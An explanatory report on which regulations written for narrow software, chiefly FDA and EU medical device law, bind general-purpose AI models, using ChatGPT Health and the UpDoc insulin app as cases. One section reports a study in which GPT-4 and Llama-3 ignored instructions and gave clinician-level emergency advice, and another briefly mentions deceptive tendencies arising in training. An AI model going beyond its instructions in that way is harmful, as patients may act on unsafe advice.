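# Which regulatory tools written for narrow algorithms can bind general-purpose AI models

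## What it takes for a rule to bind a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained to do many kinds of tasks. Other companies can build it into products its developer did not plan. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the law that applies to these models predates them and was developed for products and software with a single job. Medical device law controls what companies may sell for diagnosing or treating disease. Model risk guidance describes how banks should check the models they rely on. Anti-discrimination law limits how employers may choose between people, and product liability makes companies pay for injuries their defective products cause.

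To bind a general-purpose model, a rule has to impose a duty on an identifiable party, set a standard that someone can check, and attach a consequence for breach. A rule can cover a model on paper without requiring anyone to do anything specific.

### Narrow algorithms, general-purpose models and applications

A narrow algorithm is software built for one stated task, with a limited range of inputs and outputs. Developers choose the task first, then choose data and tests to suit it. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025), they collect the inputs and known outcomes of past cases and fit a model that reproduces the outcomes, hoping it will also get new cases right. For a credit score, the inputs might be income and debts, and the outcome whether the borrower repaid.

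Developers train general-purpose models without first choosing a specific task. They hide words in a very large body of text and train the model to fill the gaps. This method is called self-supervision because the text supplies both the question and the answer. The model builds up an internal representation of language, which it can then use to summarise a contract or debug code although nobody trained it specifically for either. Another company can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on the company's own examples, without knowing how the developer built it. Wang and colleagues count the fine-tuned model as general-purpose even if it was fine-tuned for a single prediction task.

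The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes general-purpose models from narrow ones. The Act's *Recital 97* bases the definition of a general-purpose model on its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's example of a model that exceeds this threshold and can generate text, but is not general-purpose because the only task it performs competently is transcribing speech.

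People use general-purpose models through applications, which are finished products that combine a model with prompts, data, safeguards and an interface. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction, treating a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts. An application may be much narrower than the model inside it, as a résumé screener is, or it may stay general. Recital 100 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, classifies an application as a general-purpose system if the model inside it enables it to serve a variety of purposes.

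### From developer to vendor to deployer

Three kinds of company stand between the training of a model and its effect on somebody. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells an application built on it, and the deployer uses the application on people. Other sources use different terms. In the AI Act, a developer is the "provider" of a model, and a company that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider", according to the table of terms published by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model. It also includes the recipient, a party the other vocabularies tend to leave out, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in it. A patient or a job applicant is often in that position.

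Real supply chains are more complicated than three links. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, many of them in several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model developer and the operator of its own chatbot. It is clear whom to ask when one company fills every role, but when the roles are split between organisations, the knowledge is split too. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models fail but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt the models know more about the use but are often smaller and less technically able, and the final user knows the most about the job and the least about the model.

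*Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) describes interviews in which developers early in the AI supply chain thought their work was too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while those later in the chain felt unequipped to fix what they had inherited.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer offers one model to anyone who wants to use it. A patient asks it whether chest pain can wait until Monday. A loan officer has it draft a credit memo, which sets out a bank's reasons for making or refusing a loan. An employer has it rank 1,000 job applications. A teenager confides every night in a chatbot that runs on it.

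The model is the same in each use, but the prompts, the interface, the promises made about the product and the harm a bad answer would cause all differ. Medical device law is the obvious candidate for the medical use, and bank model risk guidance for the banking use. Anti-discrimination law bears on the ranking, and product liability on the chatbot. None of the four was an obvious candidate until somebody put the model to use.

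### What older rules take for granted

Rules written for narrow algorithms rest on the assumption that a product has one purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening software all support decisions about people, so lawmakers could write common requirements of notice and non-discrimination for them. A general-purpose model may do that too, but it may also write children's stories or computer code, where the concerns are unsuitable material and security, respectively. Legal definitions contain the same assumption. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for a system, including its specific context, but a developer that sells a model for more or less everything has no such context in mind.

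A second assumption is that inputs are bounded, and testing depends on it. An evaluator of a narrow algorithm can hold back some past cases, run the software on them and count the errors. According to Wang and colleagues, such a test has an obvious target, covers the inputs that the software will receive and gives the same result when others repeat it. A patient can type anything into a general-purpose model, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the relation between these benchmarks and performance on a real task "often quite tenuous". They add that prompting and fine-tuning can make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

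A test result is also reliable only as long as the tested system stays the same. A developer can update the model underneath a vendor's application even when the vendor changes nothing. *AI Supply Chains (2025)* gives the example of a flaw in one update to GPT, OpenAI's family of models, spreading to countless downstream products.

Finally, older rules presuppose an owner who can inspect the product. With a general-purpose model, one obstacle to this is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends to the model along with whatever the user types. *Position is Power (2025)* notes that every organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others knowing. If the model starts to rank one group of applicants lower, the employer cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination caused the change. Reed and colleagues argue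 more broadly that regulation presupposes a regulated party with both knowledge and control. Some knowledge is not passed down the chain because it is commercially confidential, and some does not exist anywhere because the risk arises only when the parts are combined.

How far these assumptions fail depends on the application, and a vendor can restore some of them by narrowing it. For example, a screener that accepts only résumés for one kind of job and returns only a score has a single purpose and fairly bounded inputs. But the vendor needs the developer's cooperation to keep the model version stable and to see inside the model.

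### A test in four parts

Whether a given rule binds a general-purpose model comes down to four questions.

1. Does the law's defining term cover the thing?
2. Which party carries the duty?
3. Can anyone measure compliance?
4. What follows from a breach?

A rule binds a general-purpose model only if its terms cover the model, it is clear who must comply, and regulators can both check compliance and penalise breaches. The EU's rules for general-purpose models met all but the last of these conditions in their first year. Legislators wrote the defining term for these models, so it covered them. The European Commission identifies the provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Compliance was easy to check,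 at least for basic duties such as publishing a summary of training content. These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August 2026, so a developer that published no summary in that period was in breach but faced no fine. During that year, the Commission's AI Office offered "to collaborate closely" with developers.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

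A penalty written into a law only partly answers the fourth question. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify the candidates, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. A penalty is also weak if it depends on offenders coming forward, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the city's scheme often relies on employers to identify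 themselves.

### Kinds of legal force

The answer to the fourth question depends heavily on the type of rule. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In American usage, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers a statute gives it, generally after publishing a draft for comment. The EU also calls some of its statutes "regulations", including the AI Act. Supervisory guidance looks similar but lacks the force of law, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, confirmed in a 2021 rule. The OCC does not take enforcement action or issue supervisory criticism over a failure to follow guidance (OCC 2021).

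Non-binding guidance puts much more pressure on companies when a statute backs it. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them risks a fine of a share of its turnover if its own reading of the Act is wrong.

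Judges develop court-made liability case by case, when an injured person sues, so no official has to foresee the product or approve it. But courts generally hold people liable only for harms they could have foreseen. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes organised over the phone. One of the main points in dispute is whether the developer of a general-purpose model resembles a telephone maker.

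Rules also differ in timing. Some require a test or an approval before a product reaches users, and others apply after it has hurt someone. Rules of the first kind can prevent the injury, but they need a standard that evaluators can apply before they know the uses, and that is when general-purpose models are hardest to test. A court has an easier question because it looks back at one use and one injury, but its ruling comes too late to prevent that injury. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of this second method, with a state applying existing law to breaches by AI models and agents after they happen. Wang and colleagues doubt that later remedies are adequate where the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined both methods. It would have required developers of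 the largest models to submit safety plans and let the attorney general seek damages after a disaster.

### Binding the use, the model or the developer

A rule can attach to how someone uses a model. Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in covered employment decisions where the effect is discriminatory. A rule of this kind applies whichever AI is used, so it passes the first part of the test fairly easily. The duty usually falls on the deployer.

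Other rules apply to a model because of one of its properties. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, so its developer must also evaluate it and report incidents. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer instead, for example any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The duties could then extend beyond the models themselves to matters such as vetting staff or guarding technical secrets.

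These authors disagree about whether rules should target models or their uses, though both papers distrust training compute as a measure of danger. Wang and colleagues argue that all uses of a model share little beyond technical properties such as its size, so rules on the model itself are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are concerned with the most advanced systems, answer that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training. They also think that rules on use cover too much. A 2025 Texas bill defined a consequential decision so loosely that, on their reading, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

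A rule can place duties on the deployer, who may know little about the model, or on the developer, who may know nothing about how it is used. The AI Act tries to address this by requiring developers to document a model's capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment (2026)* interprets this requirement as including a clear statement of whether, and under what conditions, a model is suitable for high-risk work such as recruitment. The Act also encourages the AI Office to draft voluntary contract terms to help the two sides cooperate, but the same paper notes that these have yet to appear. The duties on developers are now enforceable, while legislators have postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

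Many governments have fewer options than this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* examines jurisdictions that must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. These jurisdictions can at least regulate the deployers.

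## When a general-purpose model counts as a medical device

Whether medical device law applies to a product depends on what the product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this law and can regulate software as a device only if the software meets the statutory definition. The developer of a general-purpose model may have had no medical purpose in mind, but patients will still ask the model about their chest pain and get answers.

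### The definition of a device and the proof of intent

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), defines a device to include any instrument, machine or "similar or related article, including any component, part, or accessory" intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, as long as they do not work mainly by chemical action. Whether a product qualifies depends on its intended use rather than the technology inside, so a thermometer is a device if its maker sells it for detecting fevers but not if its maker sells it for roasting meat.

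The maker of a medical device must register with the FDA, label the product properly, run a quality system and report injuries, and it often needs the agency's review before selling the product. These duties are fairly clear, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a product is a device.

The FDA's 2025 paper for an advisory committee suggests that the agency expects to deal mainly with the company that sells a medical application, although the word "component" could be read to include a general-purpose model inside it. The paper describes products that rely on "complex foundation models that may not themselves be medical devices". ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The paper is not formal policy, and "may not" leaves open whether these models are medical devices.

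The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA infers this intent from outward evidence, whatever those people privately had in mind. The evidence can include what they say in labels, advertisements and conversation, as well as the product's design or composition. It can also include the circumstances of distribution, such as the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that is neither on the label nor advertised.

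A proviso limits that last kind of evidence. The FDA will not treat a firm as intending a new use for its device solely because the firm knows that health care providers use the device that way. This leaves room for ordinary off-label use of authorised devices. However, the proviso covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and it mentions only use by health care providers. It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted and that patients use at home. Knowledge alone would not necessarily prove intent in such a case, since the regulation says only that intent "may" be shown in this way.

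The regulation also requires a distributor or seller to provide labelling for the new use if it intends an article for a different use than its supplier did. By the same logic, a vendor that turns a general-purpose model into a symptom checker takes on the duties for the symptom checker, and the developer does not take them on merely by selling access to the model.

Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) argues that with the 2021 wording the FDA abandoned the principle that a manufacturer's own expressions determine intent, so that a product can now be a device even if nobody makes a medical claim for it. In its economic analysis of the rule, the FDA maintained that it was clarifying a long-standing position. On either view, the FDA can weigh a disclaimer against other evidence.

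### Software outside the definition

In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers some decision support for clinicians. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
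2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than to health care professionals, meet the definition of a device, although the agency may choose not to enforce the law against them under other policies.

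A chatbot for doctors meets the requirement about who uses the software but may fail others. Many general-purpose models accept pictures, and the FDA counts any picture as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, whatever the reason it was taken. A holiday photo could qualify if a doctor asks about a mole in it. The requirement of independent review is also hard to meet. The FDA recommends that vendors describe the results of clinical studies and the data behind the software, so that doctors can judge whether the data represents their own patients. A vendor can run clinical studies on its own application. But *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) points out that developers train language models on diverse, nonspecific datasets, which have no patient population to describe.

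The exclusion also applies to individual functions, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. This makes sense for hospital software with separate modules, but a chatbot has one text box, and it is hard to draw a line there between explaining cholesterol and diagnosing heart disease.

The FDA revised its guidance on the criteria on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, and issued a minor correction on 29 January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version. The most important change concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several options. The FDA still regards this software as a device, but it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software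 that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The FDA does not explain in the guidance how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate.

In 2022 the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the requirement to "support" a professional. It now considers urgency mostly under the requirement for independent review, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry cannot check the basis of a recommendation. The result for urgent uses is much the same. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will not enforce device requirements for a function that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

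A separate exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The table in Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of a disease such as diabetes under enforcement discretion, meaning it goes unregulated only because the FDA chooses not to act. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, widened the wellness category to include some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. These products may tell users that seeing a professional could help, provided they do not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

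Chatbots will struggle to stay within those limits. A product leaves the wellness category if its labelling, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or includes prompts that recommend specific clinical action. A good answer about chest pain does both, because it mentions heart attacks and tells some people to call an ambulance. The developer of a general chatbot is therefore better off arguing that it never intended the product for medicine.

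Both January documents are guidance, so they do not bind the FDA or anyone else. A device under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and the FDA could end that discretion without new legislation.

### Chest pain, three products

Suppose the patient asks the chest-pain question in three products that run on the same model, and each gives the same wrong answer, that the pain is probably a pulled muscle and can wait until Monday.

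A plain chatbot is one that its developer offers for writing, coding and conversation. Its advertising makes no medical claims, so the FDA would have to rely on other evidence of intent, such as the developer's knowledge of how people use it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. But this figure includes questions about diet and exercise, and it doesn't show how many people want a diagnosis. OpenAI presumably also knows that people ask ChatGPT about tax, divorce and car repairs. Knowledge of one use among hundreds is weaker evidence of intent than it would be for a product with only two or three uses. On this evidence, the plain chatbot is probably not a medical device.

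ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced the day after the FDA issued its two guidances, is a harder case. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI describes it as supporting care from clinicians and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That description would probably keep it from counting as a medical device if only the maker's words mattered.

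But the product's design suggests that it is a medical device. OpenAI built it around personal medical information and offers to help users understand recent test results. More than 260 physicians helped shape its answers, including how urgently it encourages people to follow up with a clinician. The chest-pain patient wants to know whether to see a clinician urgently. OpenAI's work on urgency presumably makes the product safer, but it also strengthens the case that the product is an unauthorised device. It is odd for a safety law to give a stronger defence to a developer that never considered urgency and so made a worse product.

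If a vendor promises that its application will tell users whether they are having a heart attack, that promise establishes the intended use. Because the users are patients, the exclusion for decision support does not apply. It still would not apply if the vendor sold the application to doctors instead. The FDA lists software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack as a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the device requirements even if it had no part in training the model.

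### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay from May 2026 by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that the FDA could act against ChatGPT Health under the law as it stands. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A product falls under the FDA's authority if at least one of its functions is intended for diagnosing or preventing disease, whatever its other functions are for.
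2. The FDA can establish intended use from any relevant evidence, including design and actual use, so a disclaimer does not decide the matter.
3. People will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish.
4. If the product has no guardrails to prevent this, their absence is an intentional feature of its design.
5. The intended use therefore includes diagnosis from symptoms, and ChatGPT Health is a device.

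The two legal premises are sound. The claim about users is plausible, although Martin and Peile ask the reader to take it for granted.

The step from missing guardrails to intention is much weaker. Companies leave many uses unblocked without intending them, and a search engine does not become a device because it shows results for "crushing chest pain". Under the regulation, the FDA may infer intent from a product's design, but the strength of that inference depends on the rest of the evidence. It is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for a search engine because OpenAI invites users to connect their medical records. The argument is also unclear about which guardrails are missing. OpenAI trained the model to send people to clinicians when appropriate, so the premise is false if that counts as a guardrail. If only a refusal to discuss symptoms counts, the developer would have to make the product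 useless to a patient with chest pain to avoid regulation as a device, and that patient might then not be told to call an ambulance.

Martin and Peile also argue that the FDA "should be obligated" to intervene, which is a proposal for what the law ought to require. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. So even if the argument about ChatGPT Health is correct, a patient normally cannot force the FDA to act on it.

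### The case for leaving chatbots outside

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that mental health chatbots should not count as devices because they offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, and their makers do not claim to treat any condition. Apps that do claim to treat diagnosed conditions, such as Rejoyn, are already devices, and the article supports drawing the line there. It also objects to the cost of device status, since registration alone is $11,423 a year, before any spending on evidence or paperwork. It adds that many people who use these chatbots cannot easily get a human therapist.

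The concern about cost is reasonable, but the legal argument gives the makers' claims more weight than the regulation does. Some of Reason's evidence also weakens its argument. It cites a finding that the chatbot Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51%, and a company that advertised this result would come very close to making a treatment claim.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include model developers, argues more narrowly in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the FDA should decide whether each function meets the statutory definition of a medical device before it considers risk. It says that neither the use of generative AI, nor the clinical setting, nor the presence of safeguards should decide the question. This seems right as a reading of the statute. It also counts against Martin and Peile's argument, because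 if the presence of safeguards does not settle a product's status, their absence should not either.

A more practical worry is that a general chatbot might have no way to comply. The FDA authorises devices for particular uses, and a chatbot will respond to whatever users ask. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. Classifying general chatbots as devices might therefore in effect require developers to block medical questions, at least until the FDA creates a different route, which it has not yet done. The FDA's August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers only products that already meet the device definition, as Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that hundreds of comments had come in.

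The argument that a plain chatbot is not a medical device is stronger than the argument that it is. For a chatbot with "Health" in its name and access to medical records, the argument against device status rests largely on a disclaimer and the FDA's reluctance to act.

### What a model's output can prove

A model may behave like a diagnostic tool whatever its developer says about it. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025). In their prompts, a clinician described a medical case, asked for advice, and then asked for more as the situation developed. The researchers also showed the models one or more examples, based on FDA guidance, of answers that would keep software outside the device definition. Language models can respond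 differently to identical prompts, so they ran each combination five times and measured how often the output met the criteria.

Even with the examples, both models exceeded the limits, giving device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. In a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling the emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which is a job for a trained clinician.

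GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now several generations old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also changed its policy since the study, so a single recommendation to a doctor might now qualify for enforcement discretion if it was the only appropriate one. The emergency answers would still be device-like, because the doctor would have no time to check them.

Under the regulation, whether a product is a medical device depends on what the people responsible for it intend, whereas the study measured what models do. Output is still evidence of design, but its weight depends on how someone obtained it. A screenshot of a chatbot diagnosing a heart attack proves that the chatbot can do so, perhaps after a user insisted. The evidence would be stronger if the developer's own tests showed that the chatbot regularly diagnosed people against its instructions, and the developer kept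 selling it unchanged for health questions. The disclaimer would then be hard to believe. Even so, models gain the ability to diagnose from general training, just as they gain the ability to write sonnets, so that ability does not show that anyone offers the product for diagnosis.

Refusals are easier to interpret, because if a chatbot consistently declines to assess symptoms, its maker probably means what the disclaimer says. A caveat at the end of an answer is different. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes, the FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that an answer that directs action is no less directive with "talk to your doctor" added. The FDA was discussing risk, but the point also applies to intent. Weissman suggests that developers constrain models to prevent off-label medical uses, as many already do to prevent copyright infringement and the sharing of dangerous information. He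 also raises the opposite approach, a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

### Stated purpose in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also classifies products by their intended purpose, but it counts fewer kinds of evidence of that purpose than US law does. It defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention uses that the manufacturer knows about but does not advertise. A recital adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. On paper, a developer that makes no medical claims is therefore less likely to have its model regulated as a medical device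 in the EU than in the United States.

According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024), any tool sold with a specific claim of medical functionality is a medical device if its algorithm gives disease-specific advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy. The article reports that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice are available on the EU market in a way that is "likely illegal".

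Once software qualifies as a device, Rule 11 of the Regulation determines its risk class. Software that informs diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. In all three classes, an independent body has to assess the manufacturer before the manufacturer can sell the device. The heart-attack application would probably be in class III, since a patient who trusts a false reassurance may die. Clinical decision support that qualifies as a device also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, according to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (2026).

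The same paper notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not carry the CE mark that medical devices need in the EU. This is expected, since their developers claim no medical purpose for them. But the paper also reports that 72% of physicians said they used AI in practice in 2026, and that much of it was consumer tools. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the public also increasingly relies on general-purpose models for health decisions, although the developers advise against clinical use. A definition of a medical device based on the manufacturer's statements covers little of this use.

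A vendor that adapts a general-purpose model for medicine and makes a medical claim comes fully under the Regulation. It then has to define and control the product's risks for one medical purpose, although the underlying model can do many other things. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these general capabilities conflict with the Regulation's established approach to risk management.

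OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch, and its announcement gave no reason. If OpenAI offered it in the EU, a dispute over whether it is a medical device would probably concern which of the company's statements described the product's purpose, the one ruling out diagnosis or the one offering help with test results.

### Professional licensing as a substitute

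American states license doctors and therapists, and some have used this power where the FDA has not acted. Licensing laws prohibit practising a profession, or claiming to be a member of it, without a licence, so a state does not need to prove a product's intended use. Pennsylvania took this approach in May 2026, when it sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters.

Illinois instead passed a new statute, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which has been in force since August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation without the FDA's involvement.

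Federal policy threatens such laws. An executive order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, according to the Petrie-Flom Center essay. Illinois's Act is an obvious target because it is specifically about AI, whereas a licensing law that applies to everybody is harder to portray as an obstacle to AI. The states may also be able to argue that they have jurisdiction, because the practice of medicine is traditionally a state matter. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* (2026) reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties.

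Licensing laws work best against a chatbot that calls itself a psychiatrist. They fit the chest-pain case less well, because a plain chatbot claims no professional title. A court would have to decide whether its answer is medical practice or closer to a page in a medical encyclopaedia. If it is practice, the court would also have to decide who is practising, since these laws assume a human practitioner. The Illinois Act covers only therapy, and exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company can therefore still improve its legal position by being careful about what it claims to sell.

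## How device regulators test and monitor software with open-ended inputs

The vendor of the heart-attack application is selling a medical device, so it must show the FDA that the application is safe, even though nobody can list in advance what patients will type or how the model will answer. The FDA has reviewed software for decades, but most of it turned known inputs into predictable outputs.

### Risk classes, predicates and change plans

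The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low risk, such as bandages), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). A manufacturer of a class III device usually needs premarket approval, which requires proof that the device itself is safe and effective, typically from clinical trials.

Most class II devices reach the market by a cheaper route called a 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before selling the device and shows that it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a category for it through a procedure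 called De Novo classification.

Products are easiest to compare when their inputs and outputs are fixed. To compare two insulin calculators, an engineer can give both the same blood glucose readings and check the doses. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that its methods developed around software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", and that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large to sample in the traditional way.

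The rules are also built around a stable version of the software. A manufacturer must submit a new notification if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to an FDA clearance letter (2025). Filing each time is slow for software that changes every month. The FDA therefore began accepting predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer lists in the plan the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result it must get. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again.

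A change plan lets the version change, but only in ways the manufacturer knows in advance. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that as of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any device that keeps learning while in use.

### UpDoc, a language model that does not choose the dose

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared an insulin app called UpDoc (K253281). Few people noticed until the company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. According to McGuireWoods, the company described the app in that announcement as the first software medical device to use patient-facing large language models.

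UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. The doctor enters a treatment plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by voice or text. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles this conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the doctor sets a different limit.

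If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The app does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. A patient who mentioned chest pain would normally get that instruction, without the language model assessing how urgent the pain was.

The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator where patients type in their readings. UpDoc's makers argued, and the FDA agreed, that both products had the same intended use and that the main differences were the voice and chat interface, the symptom log and the lock. Both products fall under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", an example of how broadly regulators can apply old device categories.

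The company behind UpDoc ran no clinical trial. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists software documentation, cybersecurity work and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA also cleared a change plan that allows the company to adjust default settings, add newly approved insulins, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, change the interface and offer new ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing deterministic and pass all the automated tests, and readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly. The plan does not list replacing the language model among the allowed changes.

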